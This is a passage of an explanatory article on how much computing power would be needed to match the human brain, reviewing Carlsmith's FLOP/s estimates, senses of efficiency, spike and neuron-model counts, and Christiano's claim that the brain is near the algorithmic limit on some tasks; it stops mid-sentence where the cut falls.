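# The minimum computing power needed to match the human brain, and how close the brain comes to maximal efficiency

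## What "minimum" and "efficient" mean here

The minimum computing power needed to match the human brain is the lowest rate of computation at which a machine, running the best possible software, could perform every cognitive task that a human brain can. Nobody has derived this figure. Researchers have instead estimated how much computing power would be enough, mostly by counting events in the brain. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, lists estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second. An amount that is enough could still be more than the minimum, because the brain may use more computation than its tasks require.

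Early interest in the subject came from forecasters of artificial intelligence who wanted to know when machines would match people. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's processing power and predicted that cheap machines would match it in the 2020s. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a similar comparison in 2005. Both recognised that hardware alone would not be enough, and made separate arguments that the software would follow. Around 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used estimates of the brain's computing power to investigate how much computation it would take to train various kinds of AI systems. She drew on *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for which her colleague Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than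 30 experts.

### Neurons, spikes and FLOP/s

Neurons are cells specialised for signalling. A neuron typically receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them along one long fibre, the axon. When the voltage across the cell's membrane passes a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon. The axon branches at its far end and meets other cells at junctions called synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the next cell's voltage. Modellers often represent the size of this change as a single number, the synapse's weight. The weights change with experience, and many neuroscientists think they store most of what a brain has learned.

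The human brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and runs on about 20 watts, according to Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). Most estimates of its computing power count one kind of event, the arrival of a spike at a synapse (a "spike through a synapse").

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s means operations per second, and FLOP alone means a total count. The V100, a graphics processor common in AI work when Carlsmith wrote, performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s and draws 300 watts. Measuring the brain's tasks in FLOP/s requires only that a computer doing enough arithmetic could turn the same inputs into the same outputs, not that neurons themselves do arithmetic.

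### Enough, minimum and "equivalent"

Carlsmith uses a bridge analogy to explain what evidence from the brain can establish. Suppose someone wants to know whether they have enough bricks to build a bridge across a river, and one such bridge already exists. They can count its bricks or, if it is made of steel, try to estimate how many bricks would do the same job. If they find that 100,000 bricks are enough, the minimum is no higher than 100,000. It could be far lower, because they have studied only one bridge and haven't worked out the fewest bricks a bridge could need.

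A sound brain-based estimate is a ceiling in the same way. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and if so the minimum is 10^15 FLOP/s or less. Establishing a floor would require showing that no software could manage with fewer operations. Carlsmith declined to look for a floor, calling the matter "a can of worms", and pictured the minimum as the FLOP/s that superintelligent aliens would use if given the job. He also noted that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is necessary, which helps explain why the literature has many more ceilings than floors.

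Discussions most often go wrong when people speak of computing power "equivalent" to the brain. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the brain's computational power as the number of operations a typical adult brain performs per unit time. That number depends on which step the analyst treats as a basic operation, since a brain opens and closes many more ion channels per second than it passes spikes through synapses. A claim that a computer is equivalent to the brain is therefore incomplete unless it specifies in what respect.

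Carlsmith sorts the ways of finishing it into four groups. The simplest is the minimum FLOP/s required to do the brain's tasks by any method. Moravec and Kurzweil seem to have had something like this in mind. In a reply quoted in the endnotes to Carlsmith's report, Moravec wrote, "It is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it."

Another approach is to require that the machine also work in a brain-like way, but it is hard to say how brain-like. If the machine has to copy only the division of labour between the two hemispheres, it can use the most efficient method possible within each one, and the question is again about the minimum. If it has to copy more, someone must decide how much more, and the choice looks arbitrary. Carlsmith makes the same point about the video game Donkey Kong running on the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that engineers understand completely. Playing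 the game "the way the chip does it" might mean reproducing every transistor, every logic gate, or only the adding circuits, and each reading gives a different count of operations.

Another definition of the minimum counts only systems that some process could actually find, such as the first ones human engineers will build or the ones a search resembling evolution would turn up. This version is the most useful for forecasting, but it is hard to estimate because it depends on what future research will discover.

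The remaining group consists of other analogies with computers. The most promising of these defines the brain's computing power as the smallest number of FLOP/s that would suffice for every useful task an arbitrarily skilled programmer could set the brain to, given its machinery. This definition does well on a test that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*: a measure of computing power, applied to a machine that actually performs FLOPs, should count each FLOP as one FLOP. A V100 should come out at 10^14 FLOP/s, rather than the much larger figure needed to simulate its transistors. The difficulty is that nobody has drawn a clear line between programming a brain and rebuilding it.

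### The task set, and why one task fixes the minimum

The plain minimum is the best defined of these notions, once we know which tasks count. Carlsmith defines a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. Another is taking no more than a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature* as well as an average peer reviewer would. Each task has a required quality and a time limit, and must also have a range of inputs over which the performance has to hold up.

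The task set is all such tasks that a human brain can perform. It excludes tasks that depend on the brain being a physical organ, such as serving as a three-pound weight or predicting how a brain will respond to a drug. It also excludes any part of consciousness that goes beyond turning inputs into outputs. If a task needs a body, only the brain's share of the work counts.

Now take any task t in the set, and let c(t) be the smallest FLOP/s with which some program could do t to the required quality, in the time allowed, over the whole range of inputs. The minimum compute for the brain is then

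C = the largest value of c(t) over all tasks t in the set.

The minimum is the largest value, not the sum, because the machine only has to do the tasks one at a time. Carlsmith gives an example in an endnote to the Open Philanthropy report. If Einstein's physics takes x FLOP/s and Toni Morrison's novels take y, the machine needs the larger of x and y, not x + y.

Three invented tasks, with invented numbers, illustrate the definition. For simplicity, the FLOP/s needed is the total number of operations divided by the time allowed.

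| Invented task | Fewest operations that suffice | Time allowed | FLOP/s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up a column of 60 numbers | about 60 | 1 minute | 1 |
| Recognise a friend's face in a crowd | 5 × 10^10 | half a second | 10^11 |
| Review a scientific paper | 6 × 10^18 | 1 week (6 × 10^5 seconds) | 10^13 |

If these were the only tasks, the minimum would be 10^13 FLOP/s, set by the paper review alone. Reducing the computation needed for face recognition would therefore leave the minimum unchanged. If the review needed a thousandth of the computation, it would take only 10^10 FLOP/s, but the minimum would fall only to 10^11, because face recognition would then be the most demanding task. The review takes about a hundred million times as many operations as recognising a face, but it needs only a hundred times the FLOP/s because the reviewer has a week.

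One task in the set that no program can do with less computing power is therefore enough to prove a floor, while proving a ceiling requires covering every task, including those nobody has thought to test. Adding tasks to the set can raise the minimum but never lower it, and relaxing a deadline or a quality standard can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

The minimum also depends, sometimes heavily, on the range of inputs. In the satisfiability problem, a solver receives a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables and must determine whether any setting of them makes it true. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps, which is about a billion for 30 variables. Many formulas can be solved far faster, but for the worst ones, Christiano reports a rough consensus among computer scientists that trying everything is close to the best anyone can do. Solving the formulas people usually meet can therefore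 take far less computation than solving any formula, so a claim about the minimum is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

### Four kinds of efficiency

How far the minimum lies below the brain-based upper bounds depends on how efficient the brain is. People use "efficient" in at least four senses, and evidence that the brain is efficient in one sense is often no evidence that it is efficient in another.

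Algorithmic efficiency compares the number of operations a method uses with the number the best possible method would use on the same task. A clerk looking for a name in an alphabetical list of a million makes about 500,000 comparisons on average by reading from the top, but only about 20 by repeatedly halving the list. The algorithmic efficiency of reading from the top is therefore at most 20 in 500,000, or 0.004 per cent.

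This is the sense of efficiency that bears directly on the minimum, and the brain's efficiency must vary enormously from task to task. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a web page that accompanies one of his books, Moravec rated the whole brain at about 10^14 computer instructions per second, and a person's ability to do general-purpose calculation step by step at less than one instruction per second. If both figures are roughly right, a person imitating a computer achieves less than one part in 10^14 of the brain's computing power. Moravec guessed that Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of about 1 in 30, because the chess computer Deep Blue had reached champion level with about that fraction of the brain's power. Kasparov's efficiency may have been even lower, since another method might need less computation than Deep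 Blue's.

Let B be the FLOP/s equivalent of the brain's machinery in full use. On a given task, the brain engages some share u of that machinery and runs its method with algorithmic efficiency e, so the best program would need e × u × B. The minimum is B multiplied by the largest value of e × u for any single task. If B is 10^15, a task that engages half the brain at 1 per cent efficiency would put the minimum at at least 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The minimum is close to B only if some task engages most of the brain and the brain's method for it is close to the most efficient possible. Christiano thinks such a task probably exists.

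Energy efficiency is a property of hardware. It measures how close a device's energy use per operation is to the physical minimum, whatever the operation is for. Carlsmith calculates that a V100 GPU uses about a billion times as much energy per FLOP as the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit of information.

Statistical efficiency measures how well a decision uses the available information. Suppose four equally noisy thermometers hang in a room. An ideal observer, one that makes the best possible use of the information, would average all four readings. Someone who reads only one thermometer uses a quarter of the information and has a statistical efficiency of 25 per cent.

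Learning efficiency is how little experience or computation it takes to acquire a skill. Open Philanthropy quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that a child learns what a giraffe is from one crude drawing in a picture book, while deep learning systems need thousands or even millions of examples. Carlsmith adds that such comparisons do not seem straightforward. The child has already spent years looking at the world, and a network already trained on plenty of other material can also learn from far fewer examples than an untrained one.

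A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a program estimates a room's temperature from four thermometers by testing every value to a millionth of a degree and keeping the one that best fits the readings. Its answer is as good as the ideal observer's, so its statistical efficiency is essentially perfect, but it uses millions of operations where three additions and a division would do. On an excellent chip, the program would also be energy-efficient, in the sense that each unnecessary operation would use very little energy. Similarly, the clerk who reads the list from the top uses a slow method but may have learned it from a single demonstration.

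The brain's 20-watt power supply is evidence about the energy cost of whatever the brain does, so someone could accept that the cost is remarkably low and still believe that most of the activity is unnecessary. Similarly, people could come close to an ideal observer on some perceptual task and still use many operations to do it. Concluding from either fact that the brain computes with few operations requires a further premise that links the two kinds of efficiency.

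### What FLOP/s leave out

A computer also needs to store information and move it around. Christiano lists memory, communication and number of operations as separate resources in nearly every theoretical model of computing, and a shortage of any one can leave the others idle. Memory might well be the tighter constraint for a machine that matches the brain. If each synapse stores about one byte, the brain holds 10^14 to 10^15 bytes. Carlsmith estimates that storing that much would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100 GPUs, whereas ten would supply 10^15 FLOP/s.

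Memory and computation can partly substitute for each other. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synaptic weights, so his program used extra computation to regenerate the network's anatomy at every time step. Conversely, a machine with unrealistically large memory could store an answer for every possible input and look it up with almost no arithmetic. The minimum in FLOP/s would then be close to zero and of no interest. Carlsmith therefore assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy, but not an unrealistic abundance of either. The minimum needs the same condition, which makes it a little vague. The work in a FLOP also varies with precision. According to figures Carlsmith cites, a digital circuit for multiplying takes about 3,000 transistors at 8 bits and more than 20,000 at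 32 bits.

Finally, the minimum covers only the computation needed to run a system, and creating one can take far more. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, but its developers used about 10^19 FLOP to train it, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, played about 5 million games against itself in training. The definition of the minimum assumes the best possible software and excludes the computation needed to find it, so even a very low figure would be little help in predicting when anyone will write or train such software. Learning counts when it is part of the task. If the task is to pick up the rules of an unfamiliar card game and play it well by the end of the evening, the minimum FLOP/s must be enough for whatever the machine has to learn that evening, but it excludes the earlier training that enabled the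 machine to learn so quickly.

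## How many operations the brain performs: the usual count and the case for a higher one

The usual approach counts the brain's signalling events and assigns each one a number of operations. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method. The goal is a computer model that performs every task as well as a typical brain, however much biology it leaves out. If the assigned operations cover everything such a model needs, the resulting number of FLOP/s is enough. Carlsmith claims only that his figures are enough, so each is at best an upper bound on the minimum.

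The method can ignore most of the brain's chemistry because a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets every cell's signals right can therefore skip or summarise the rest. That leaves three main things to compute: the effect of spikes at synapses, whether each neuron fires, and learning.

### Spikes through synapses

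Carlsmith lists about ten published estimates, going back to 1989, that multiply the number of synapses by an average firing rate. They run from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. The estimates differ mainly in the values used for those two numbers and hardly at all in approach, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because a mistake in the approach would affect them all.

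Estimates differ in good part because they assume different firing rates. Some older ones assume around 100 spikes per second. Neurons can fire that fast, but recordings from living animals usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. Even those figures may be too high, because electrodes tend to detect active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

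Energy sets a firmer limit on how often neurons fire. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that one spike in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses about 2.4 × 10^9 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, and that the cortex uses about 3.4 × 10^21 of these molecules a minute. Divided among some 16 billion cortical neurons, that would be enough for about 1.5 spikes per neuron per second if the cortex used its energy for nothing else. But the cortex also needs energy to keep its neurons at their resting voltage, among other things, and Lennie estimated the actual average at 0.16 spikes per second. Even when he chose values that all tended to understate the energy used per spike, he got only 0.94. An average of 13 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole body uses.

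Carlsmith therefore works with 0.1 to 1 spike per second:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.

If the true average were 10 spikes per second, the top of this range would rise to 10^16, but that would mean Lennie's estimate was too low by a factor of ten or more.

### From spikes to FLOP/s

In the simplest model, each spike that reaches a synapse requires one addition, of the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The addition doesn't have to be precise. Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

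Real synapses release their chemicals in small packets, and whether a spike releases a packet is partly a matter of chance. Christiano thinks this randomness takes little computation to imitate. In Open Philanthropy's notes, he estimates that drawing a random outcome for ten packets at 8-bit precision would take about as much energy as one FLOP. A spike's effect also lasts for some time as channels in the receiving cell open and close, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for following that response over 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith's high estimate is 100 FLOP per spike, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves room for unknown complications. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, synapses need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

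Firing decisions look as if they should cost next to nothing by comparison, since there are a thousand to ten thousand synapses for every neuron. But in this count a synapse costs something only when a spike arrives, which happens once a second at most on average, while most neuron models recalculate the cell's state a thousand times a second or more. The two ratios roughly cancel. What firing decisions cost then depends on how elaborate a model of the neuron has to be:

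| Model of the neuron | Operations | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind used in AI, which turns negative totals into zero | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model, two short equations | 13 every millisecond | 1.3 × 10^4 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for ion currents, treating the cell as a single compartment | 120 every tenth of a millisecond | 1.2 × 10^6 | about 10^17 |

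Carlsmith regards the Izhikevich model as a decent default and the Hodgkin–Huxley equations as more detailed than necessary. He suspects that a large share of computational neuroscientists with a view would agree. Simple models have done quite well at predicting when neurons fire. One that Brette and Gerstner published in 2005 correctly predicted 96 per cent of a more detailed model's spikes to within 2 milliseconds. But nobody knows how faithful the detailed models are to real neurons, and many experiments on real cells inject current directly into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites.

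The estimate also has to include learning. Researchers don't agree on how brains learn, so Carlsmith looked at how much computation various learning rules would need. In the classic Hebbian rules, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity on either side of it, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The gradient methods behind most modern AI roughly double the computation needed to run a network. A scheme by Benna and Fusi, which gives each synapse several interacting variables so that new memories don't wipe out old ones, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. Many of the physical changes involved in learning are also slow. In one study, adult mice lost and regrew only 3 to 5 per cent of their dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, over two weeks. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, but leaves open the possibility that the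 true figure is negligible.

Carlsmith adds nothing for the brain's other signals, such as hormone-like chemicals that spread between cells and the activity of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Most of these signals are slower or less precisely aimed than spikes. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. Direct electrical connections between neurons are harder to dismiss, because they are very fast and a model might have to update them at every time step. He leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to treat them as minor.

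The three budgets come to about 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith rounds this to 10^13 to 10^17 because he thinks anything more exact would be misleading. The similarity between the separate budgets' ranges means little, because he did not work them out independently. He started from one FLOP per spike and then noticed that a hundredfold allowance would cover most of the complications he knew of.

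Carlsmith is only modestly confident overall. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10 per cent. He could therefore still give substantial probability to figures between 10^15 and 10^21, including some well above the range he finds most plausible. He bases the 10^21 figure partly on this count and partly on physical limits on energy use. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

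### The retina as a sample of the brain

One way to check the count is to find a piece of the brain whose job engineers can already do, see how much computation the job takes, and scale up. Moravec used the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million cells, called ganglion cells, carry its output to the brain. Moravec treated each of them as reporting on an edge or a movement in its own patch of the scene, ten times a second, and his experience with robot vision suggested that each such report takes about 100 calculations:

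10^6 cells × 10 reports per second × 100 calculations = 10^9 calculations per second.

Most of the uncertainty comes from scaling the retina estimate up to the whole brain. The brain has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, uses about 4,000 times as much energy, and has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Depending on the ratio used, Moravec's retina estimate implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. Moravec preferred to scale by mass and volume, arguing that retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, and got 10^14. Anders Sandberg, a co-author of a 2008 study of brain emulation, preferred neuron counts, which give lower figures.

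Moravec's figure is consistent with the spike count, but it leaves out much of what the retina does. The retina also anticipates the path of a moving object and signals when a regularly repeated stimulus fails to appear. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the ganglion cells' actual spikes, and these networks need far more computation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) used a three-layer network on salamander cells. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the real responses, compared with about 0.8 between the cells' own responses to repeats of the same stimulus. Batty and colleagues (2017) used a different kind of network on primate cells and captured about 80 per cent of the variation that any model could explain. Carlsmith estimates that the first would take about 10^13 FLOP/s for a whole retina and the second about 10^14, or 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's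 figure. Scaled up to the brain, these estimates give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence for figures above 10^17, and it may be even weaker than he suggests. The salamander network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s however many cells it predicts, since nearly all the computation happens in the layers they share. Carlsmith's figure of about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell assumes that 2,500 cells share the network. If only the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment share it, the figure is around 200 times higher. Because the result depends so heavily on this assumption, it is a poor guide to how much computation a retina performs. The researchers were also trying to predict spikes accurately, and a network large enough to do that may be much larger than necessary. But the estimate could also be too low, because the networks were given only a narrow range of small black-and-white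 images, and a full replacement for the retina would have to cope with everything from starlight to noon. The rest of the brain also probably changes more with experience than the retina does and has many more loops in its wiring, either of which could mean it needs more computation per cell.

### What the brain's wiring can carry

Christiano proposed a check that doesn't require knowing what neurons compute. It uses the amount of information that moves around the brain, which is easier to estimate than the number of operations the brain performs because spikes along axons seem to carry most of the information that travels long distances. If a neuron fires about once a second and the timing of the spike matters to the nearest millisecond, the spike can occur at any of 1,000 possible moments, so its timing carries about 10 bits. Timing to the nearest microsecond would only double this, to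 about 20 bits.

From the number and length of the brain's fibres, Christiano estimated that the brain moves at most about 10^9 bytes per second over long distances and 10^11 among nearby neurons, meaning the ten million or so that a neuron could reach. A V100 moves about 10^12 bytes per second between the chip and its memory, and 3 × 10^11 to and from other chips. That is 10 times the brain's rate at short range and 300 times its rate at long range. Without other information, we have no reason to expect two computers with comparable communication to differ greatly in computing power. Christiano therefore guessed that the brain's computing power is about that of a V100 or less, or no more than about 10^14 FLOP/s.

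The weak point of Christiano's argument is that we can measure other things besides communication, such as memory. Carlsmith observes that matching the brain's memory would take thousands of V100s, as the storage figures given earlier imply. Reasoning from memory the way Christiano reasons from communication gives an estimate of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s or more for the brain. The ratio of computing to communication in human-made machines has also changed over the years. Ordinary processors do much less arithmetic per byte moved than a V100, and applying their ratio to the brain would give a very low figure.

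A related calculation uses a supercomputer benchmark that measures how many links a machine follows per second as it searches a large random network of points and links. The unit is "traversed edges per second" (TEPS). AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats neurons as the points, synapses as the links, and each spike through a synapse as following one link. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the brain scores between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The supercomputer record in November 2014 was 2.3 × 10^13, near the bottom of this range. Eight leading supercomputers that AI Impacts examined could perform 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. At that ratio, the brain's score corresponds to about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

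This estimate is only partly independent support for the upper half of Carlsmith's range, because the brain's score in TEPS is again the number of spikes through synapses. The only new element is the ratio, which replaces 1 to 100 FLOP per spike with 500 to 600 and reflects how engineers built a few supercomputers around 2014. The analogy is also inexact, since a point in the benchmark's network has about 32 links on average, while AI Impacts estimates 3,600 to 6,400 for a neuron. Multiplying synapses by the average firing rate of neurons also assumes that neurons that fire often have no more synapses than those that fire rarely, which nobody has established.

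### The case that single neurons compute much more

The usual count assumes that a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. There is good reason to doubt that cortical neurons are this simple. Their dendrites contain channels that can set off local spikes, so several inputs arriving together on one branch can have a very different effect from the same inputs spread across many branches. Moore and colleagues (2017), recording from living animals, found that dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during deep sleep and ten times as often during exploration. Spikes use a lot of energy, so an animal would be unlikely to produce so many if they did nothing useful.

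Evidence for a higher count comes from David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, who asked in 2020 how large an artificial network has to be to do what one neuron does. Because no one can record all of a living neuron's inputs at once, they used a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex, a large neuron with a long, elaborate dendritic tree. They fed it random spikes through 1,278 input channels, recorded its voltage and output spikes, and trained networks to predict both from the inputs, millisecond by millisecond. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each. It accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage. Given a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike and another without, it had a 99.1 per cent chance of assigning the higher spike probability to the one with the spike, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

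They then removed the current through NMDA receptors from the simulated cell. These receptors are channels in the receiving membrane that open fully only when a chemical signal arrives and the local voltage is already raised, so the effect of one input depends on nearby inputs. Without that current, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate the cell. Most of the difficulty therefore came from a known feature of real synapses, not simply from the simulation's detail.

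Carlsmith estimated how much computation the network needs, and Beniaguev told him that the estimate looked about right. The network performs about 10 million multiplications, each with an addition, to simulate one millisecond of the neuron's activity. That is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The simple count gives about 1,300 FLOP/s for a neuron with 1,278 inputs that each arrive once a second, so the network's figure is more than ten million times higher.

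Another argument for a higher count is that synapses may do relevant computation between spikes. The usual count includes a synapse's operations only when a spike arrives, but many simulations update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, so even one FLOP per update puts the total at or above the top of Carlsmith's range. Shorter steps would raise the total further, and some parts of the nervous system do work on very short timescales. For example, neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds.

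How much dendrites add to the estimate depends on how operations are counted. Suppose we count one FLOP for every input at every step, plus 10 for comparing the sum with a threshold. A neuron with 1,000 inputs then needs 1,010 FLOP per step. If the inputs are divided among ten dendritic branches, each of which sums its own 100 inputs and applies its own threshold, the total rises only to 1,120. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the project, suggested that the tree structure generally limits this added computation, because a branching tree can't have more such junctions than inputs. But the usual count assigns one FLOP to each incoming spike, so 1,000 inputs that each spike once per second require only about one FLOP per millisecond. If a hundred dendritic branches then need recalculating every millisecond, the total rises a hundredfold or more.

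Christiano doubts that a model would have to recalculate so often. It could gather a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then compute all the spikes for that period at once. The brain's loops limit the length of this period, since a neuron's output may affect its own input, but it can be at least as long as a spike takes to travel down the axon. Existing simulations already skip some updates. One by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) updated neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrived.

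Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted expected higher numbers or would not rule them out. Eric Jonas thought that a neuron with active dendrites could conceivably require one to five orders of magnitude more computation than one that only sums its inputs. Konrad Kording argued that the brain may learn by adjusting its ion channels as well as its synapses, and there are far more channels than synapses. Stephen Larson, who works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*, thinks very simple neuron models are unlikely to prove adequate. He told Carlsmith that no model yet captures even half of what the worm's nervous system does, although it has only 302 neurons and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the consensus fell between a level of detail that Sandberg and his co-author Nick Bostrom estimated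 would require 10^18 FLOP/s and one they estimated would require 10^25, though people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample.

The worm is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a lack of data, rather than of computing power, seems to be holding that project back. Researchers lack measurements of what the worm's cells do, and without enough data a model can fail however many FLOP/s it has.

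### Cheaper stand-ins for the same neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London described their network as an upper bound on the complexity of the neuron, and released their data so that others could look for a smaller model. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) presented one in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. They suspected that the seven-layer network was large because it has no memory, and so must recompute the neuron's state at every step from a long window of past inputs. A real neuron carries its state forward in its voltage and chemistry.

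Their model, the ELM neuron, also carries its state forward. It keeps a small set of internal variables, each of which fades at its own rate, and at each step a small network updates them using their current values and the new inputs. It matched the original network's score of 0.991 on the same simulated cell with about 53,000 adjustable parameters instead of about 10 million. A second version, which first adds up neighbouring inputs as a dendritic branch might, needed only about 8,000. Even a standard recurrent network, an older design that also carries its state forward, needed only 266,000. Both ELM versions predicted the voltage much better than the original network had.

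These parameter counts can be roughly converted to operations, because each parameter in networks of this kind takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per step. With steps of one millisecond, the 53,000-parameter model would need about 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron and the 8,000-parameter model about 1.6 × 10^7. For 10^11 neurons, the totals are roughly 10^19 and 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The same conversion gives 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron for the seven-layer network, which matches Carlsmith's estimate.

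So the better design removes two to three of the extra orders of magnitude, leaving a figure still ten to a hundred times the top of Carlsmith's range. Part of the remaining excess comes from treating every neuron as a large cortical cell. About 80 per cent of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with few synapses. Applying the smaller ELM model only to the cortex's 16 billion neurons gives about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly the top of Carlsmith's range. This estimate leaves out learning and the rest of the brain, and a cortical neuron may well have several times the simulation's 1,278 inputs, so the true figure under this approach could easily be higher.

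The ELM results still show that a layer 5 cell, or at least the simulation of one, does something more complicated than add its inputs. Accurate prediction took between 10 and 20 internal variables, far more than simple neuron models usually have. When Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer that lets inputs interact, the predictions became much worse.

It is unclear whether the brain's work depends on that complication. The networks learned to reproduce spikes to the millisecond in response to random inputs, and nobody has shown that a person's performance on any task depends on such accuracy. Beniaguev and his co-authors proposed the score of 0.991 as good enough, but it is not a requirement of the tasks themselves. Because most milliseconds contain no spike, a network could reach that score and still predict a fair number of spikes that don't occur. These operation counts are too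 low if tasks require better prediction, and much too high if only average firing rates matter.

Another objection is that a system can be hard to predict without being good at computing. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to forecast but can't do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and his co-authors have proposed trying to teach a single living layer 5 neuron to do something their network can do, such as tell handwritten digits apart. This test would address the objection, and success would be strong evidence that the simple count misses a great deal of useful work. Christiano is very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

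### What a higher count would change

Suppose neurons turned out to be as complicated as the strongest advocates of that view believe, and a faithful model of the brain needed 10^21 FLOP/s. This would raise the ceiling that comes from copying the brain neuron by neuron, and undermine any lower ceiling that depended on neurons being simple. For example, it would remove the support for a claim that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough because one FLOP per spike captures everything important. It would not affect a ceiling of 10^15 FLOP/s established in some other way, such as by a working machine that did all the tasks.

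A larger value of B, the brain's own computing power, need not raise the minimum, because the efficiency in the earlier formula may be lower. Suppose the best possible program could do the most demanding task in the set with 10^13 FLOP/s. If B is 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain's efficiency on that task is one in a hundred. If B is instead 10^21, the program still needs 10^13, and the brain's efficiency is only one in a hundred million.

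A higher count implies a higher minimum only if, for some task, no program could do without the extra operations. Even if a neuron could read handwritten digits, that would not establish this, since a program might read them with fewer operations. Christiano believes that on at least one demanding task the brain comes within a factor of ten or a hundred of the best possible method. If he is right, every order of magnitude added to B raises the minimum by about as much.

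## The case that the brain is near the algorithmic limit on some tasks

In conversations with Carlsmith in 2019 and 2020, Christiano claimed that on at least one task the brain's method is probably about as efficient as any. He therefore expected that a machine that has to work in a brain-like way would not need materially more FLOP/s than one that only has to do the brain's tasks. His claim about the brain's efficiency is the main reason to think that brain-based estimates are evidence about the minimum computing power needed, and not only about how much is enough.

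The more detailed version of the claim, in notes that Open Philanthropy published, assumes a broad range of tasks and requires similarly useful performance on every input that a brain could meet. The claim is that, for at least one of these tasks and some set of inputs, the brain's method is likely both to be within an order of magnitude or two of the best possible efficiency and to use a substantial portion of the brain's computational resources.

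Christiano gave a general argument that the brain is near the algorithmic limit on some task, but he did not name one. He expects most algorithms to do reasonably well on some family of inputs. The brain performs a huge number of tasks, and anyone can define more by changing the inputs or the standard of success, so only a small fraction of its methods would have to be near-optimal for such a task to exist. Carlsmith reported the claim but wrote that he did not investigate it. He also made it slightly stronger than it is in the notes by writing that the brain uses "most" of its resources on the task.

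### From the claim to a floor

Suppose a task occupies a share s of the brain's machinery, and the brain's method uses at most k times as many operations as the best possible one. Its algorithmic efficiency is then at least 1/k, so by the earlier formula, with B again standing for the brain's FLOP/s in full use,

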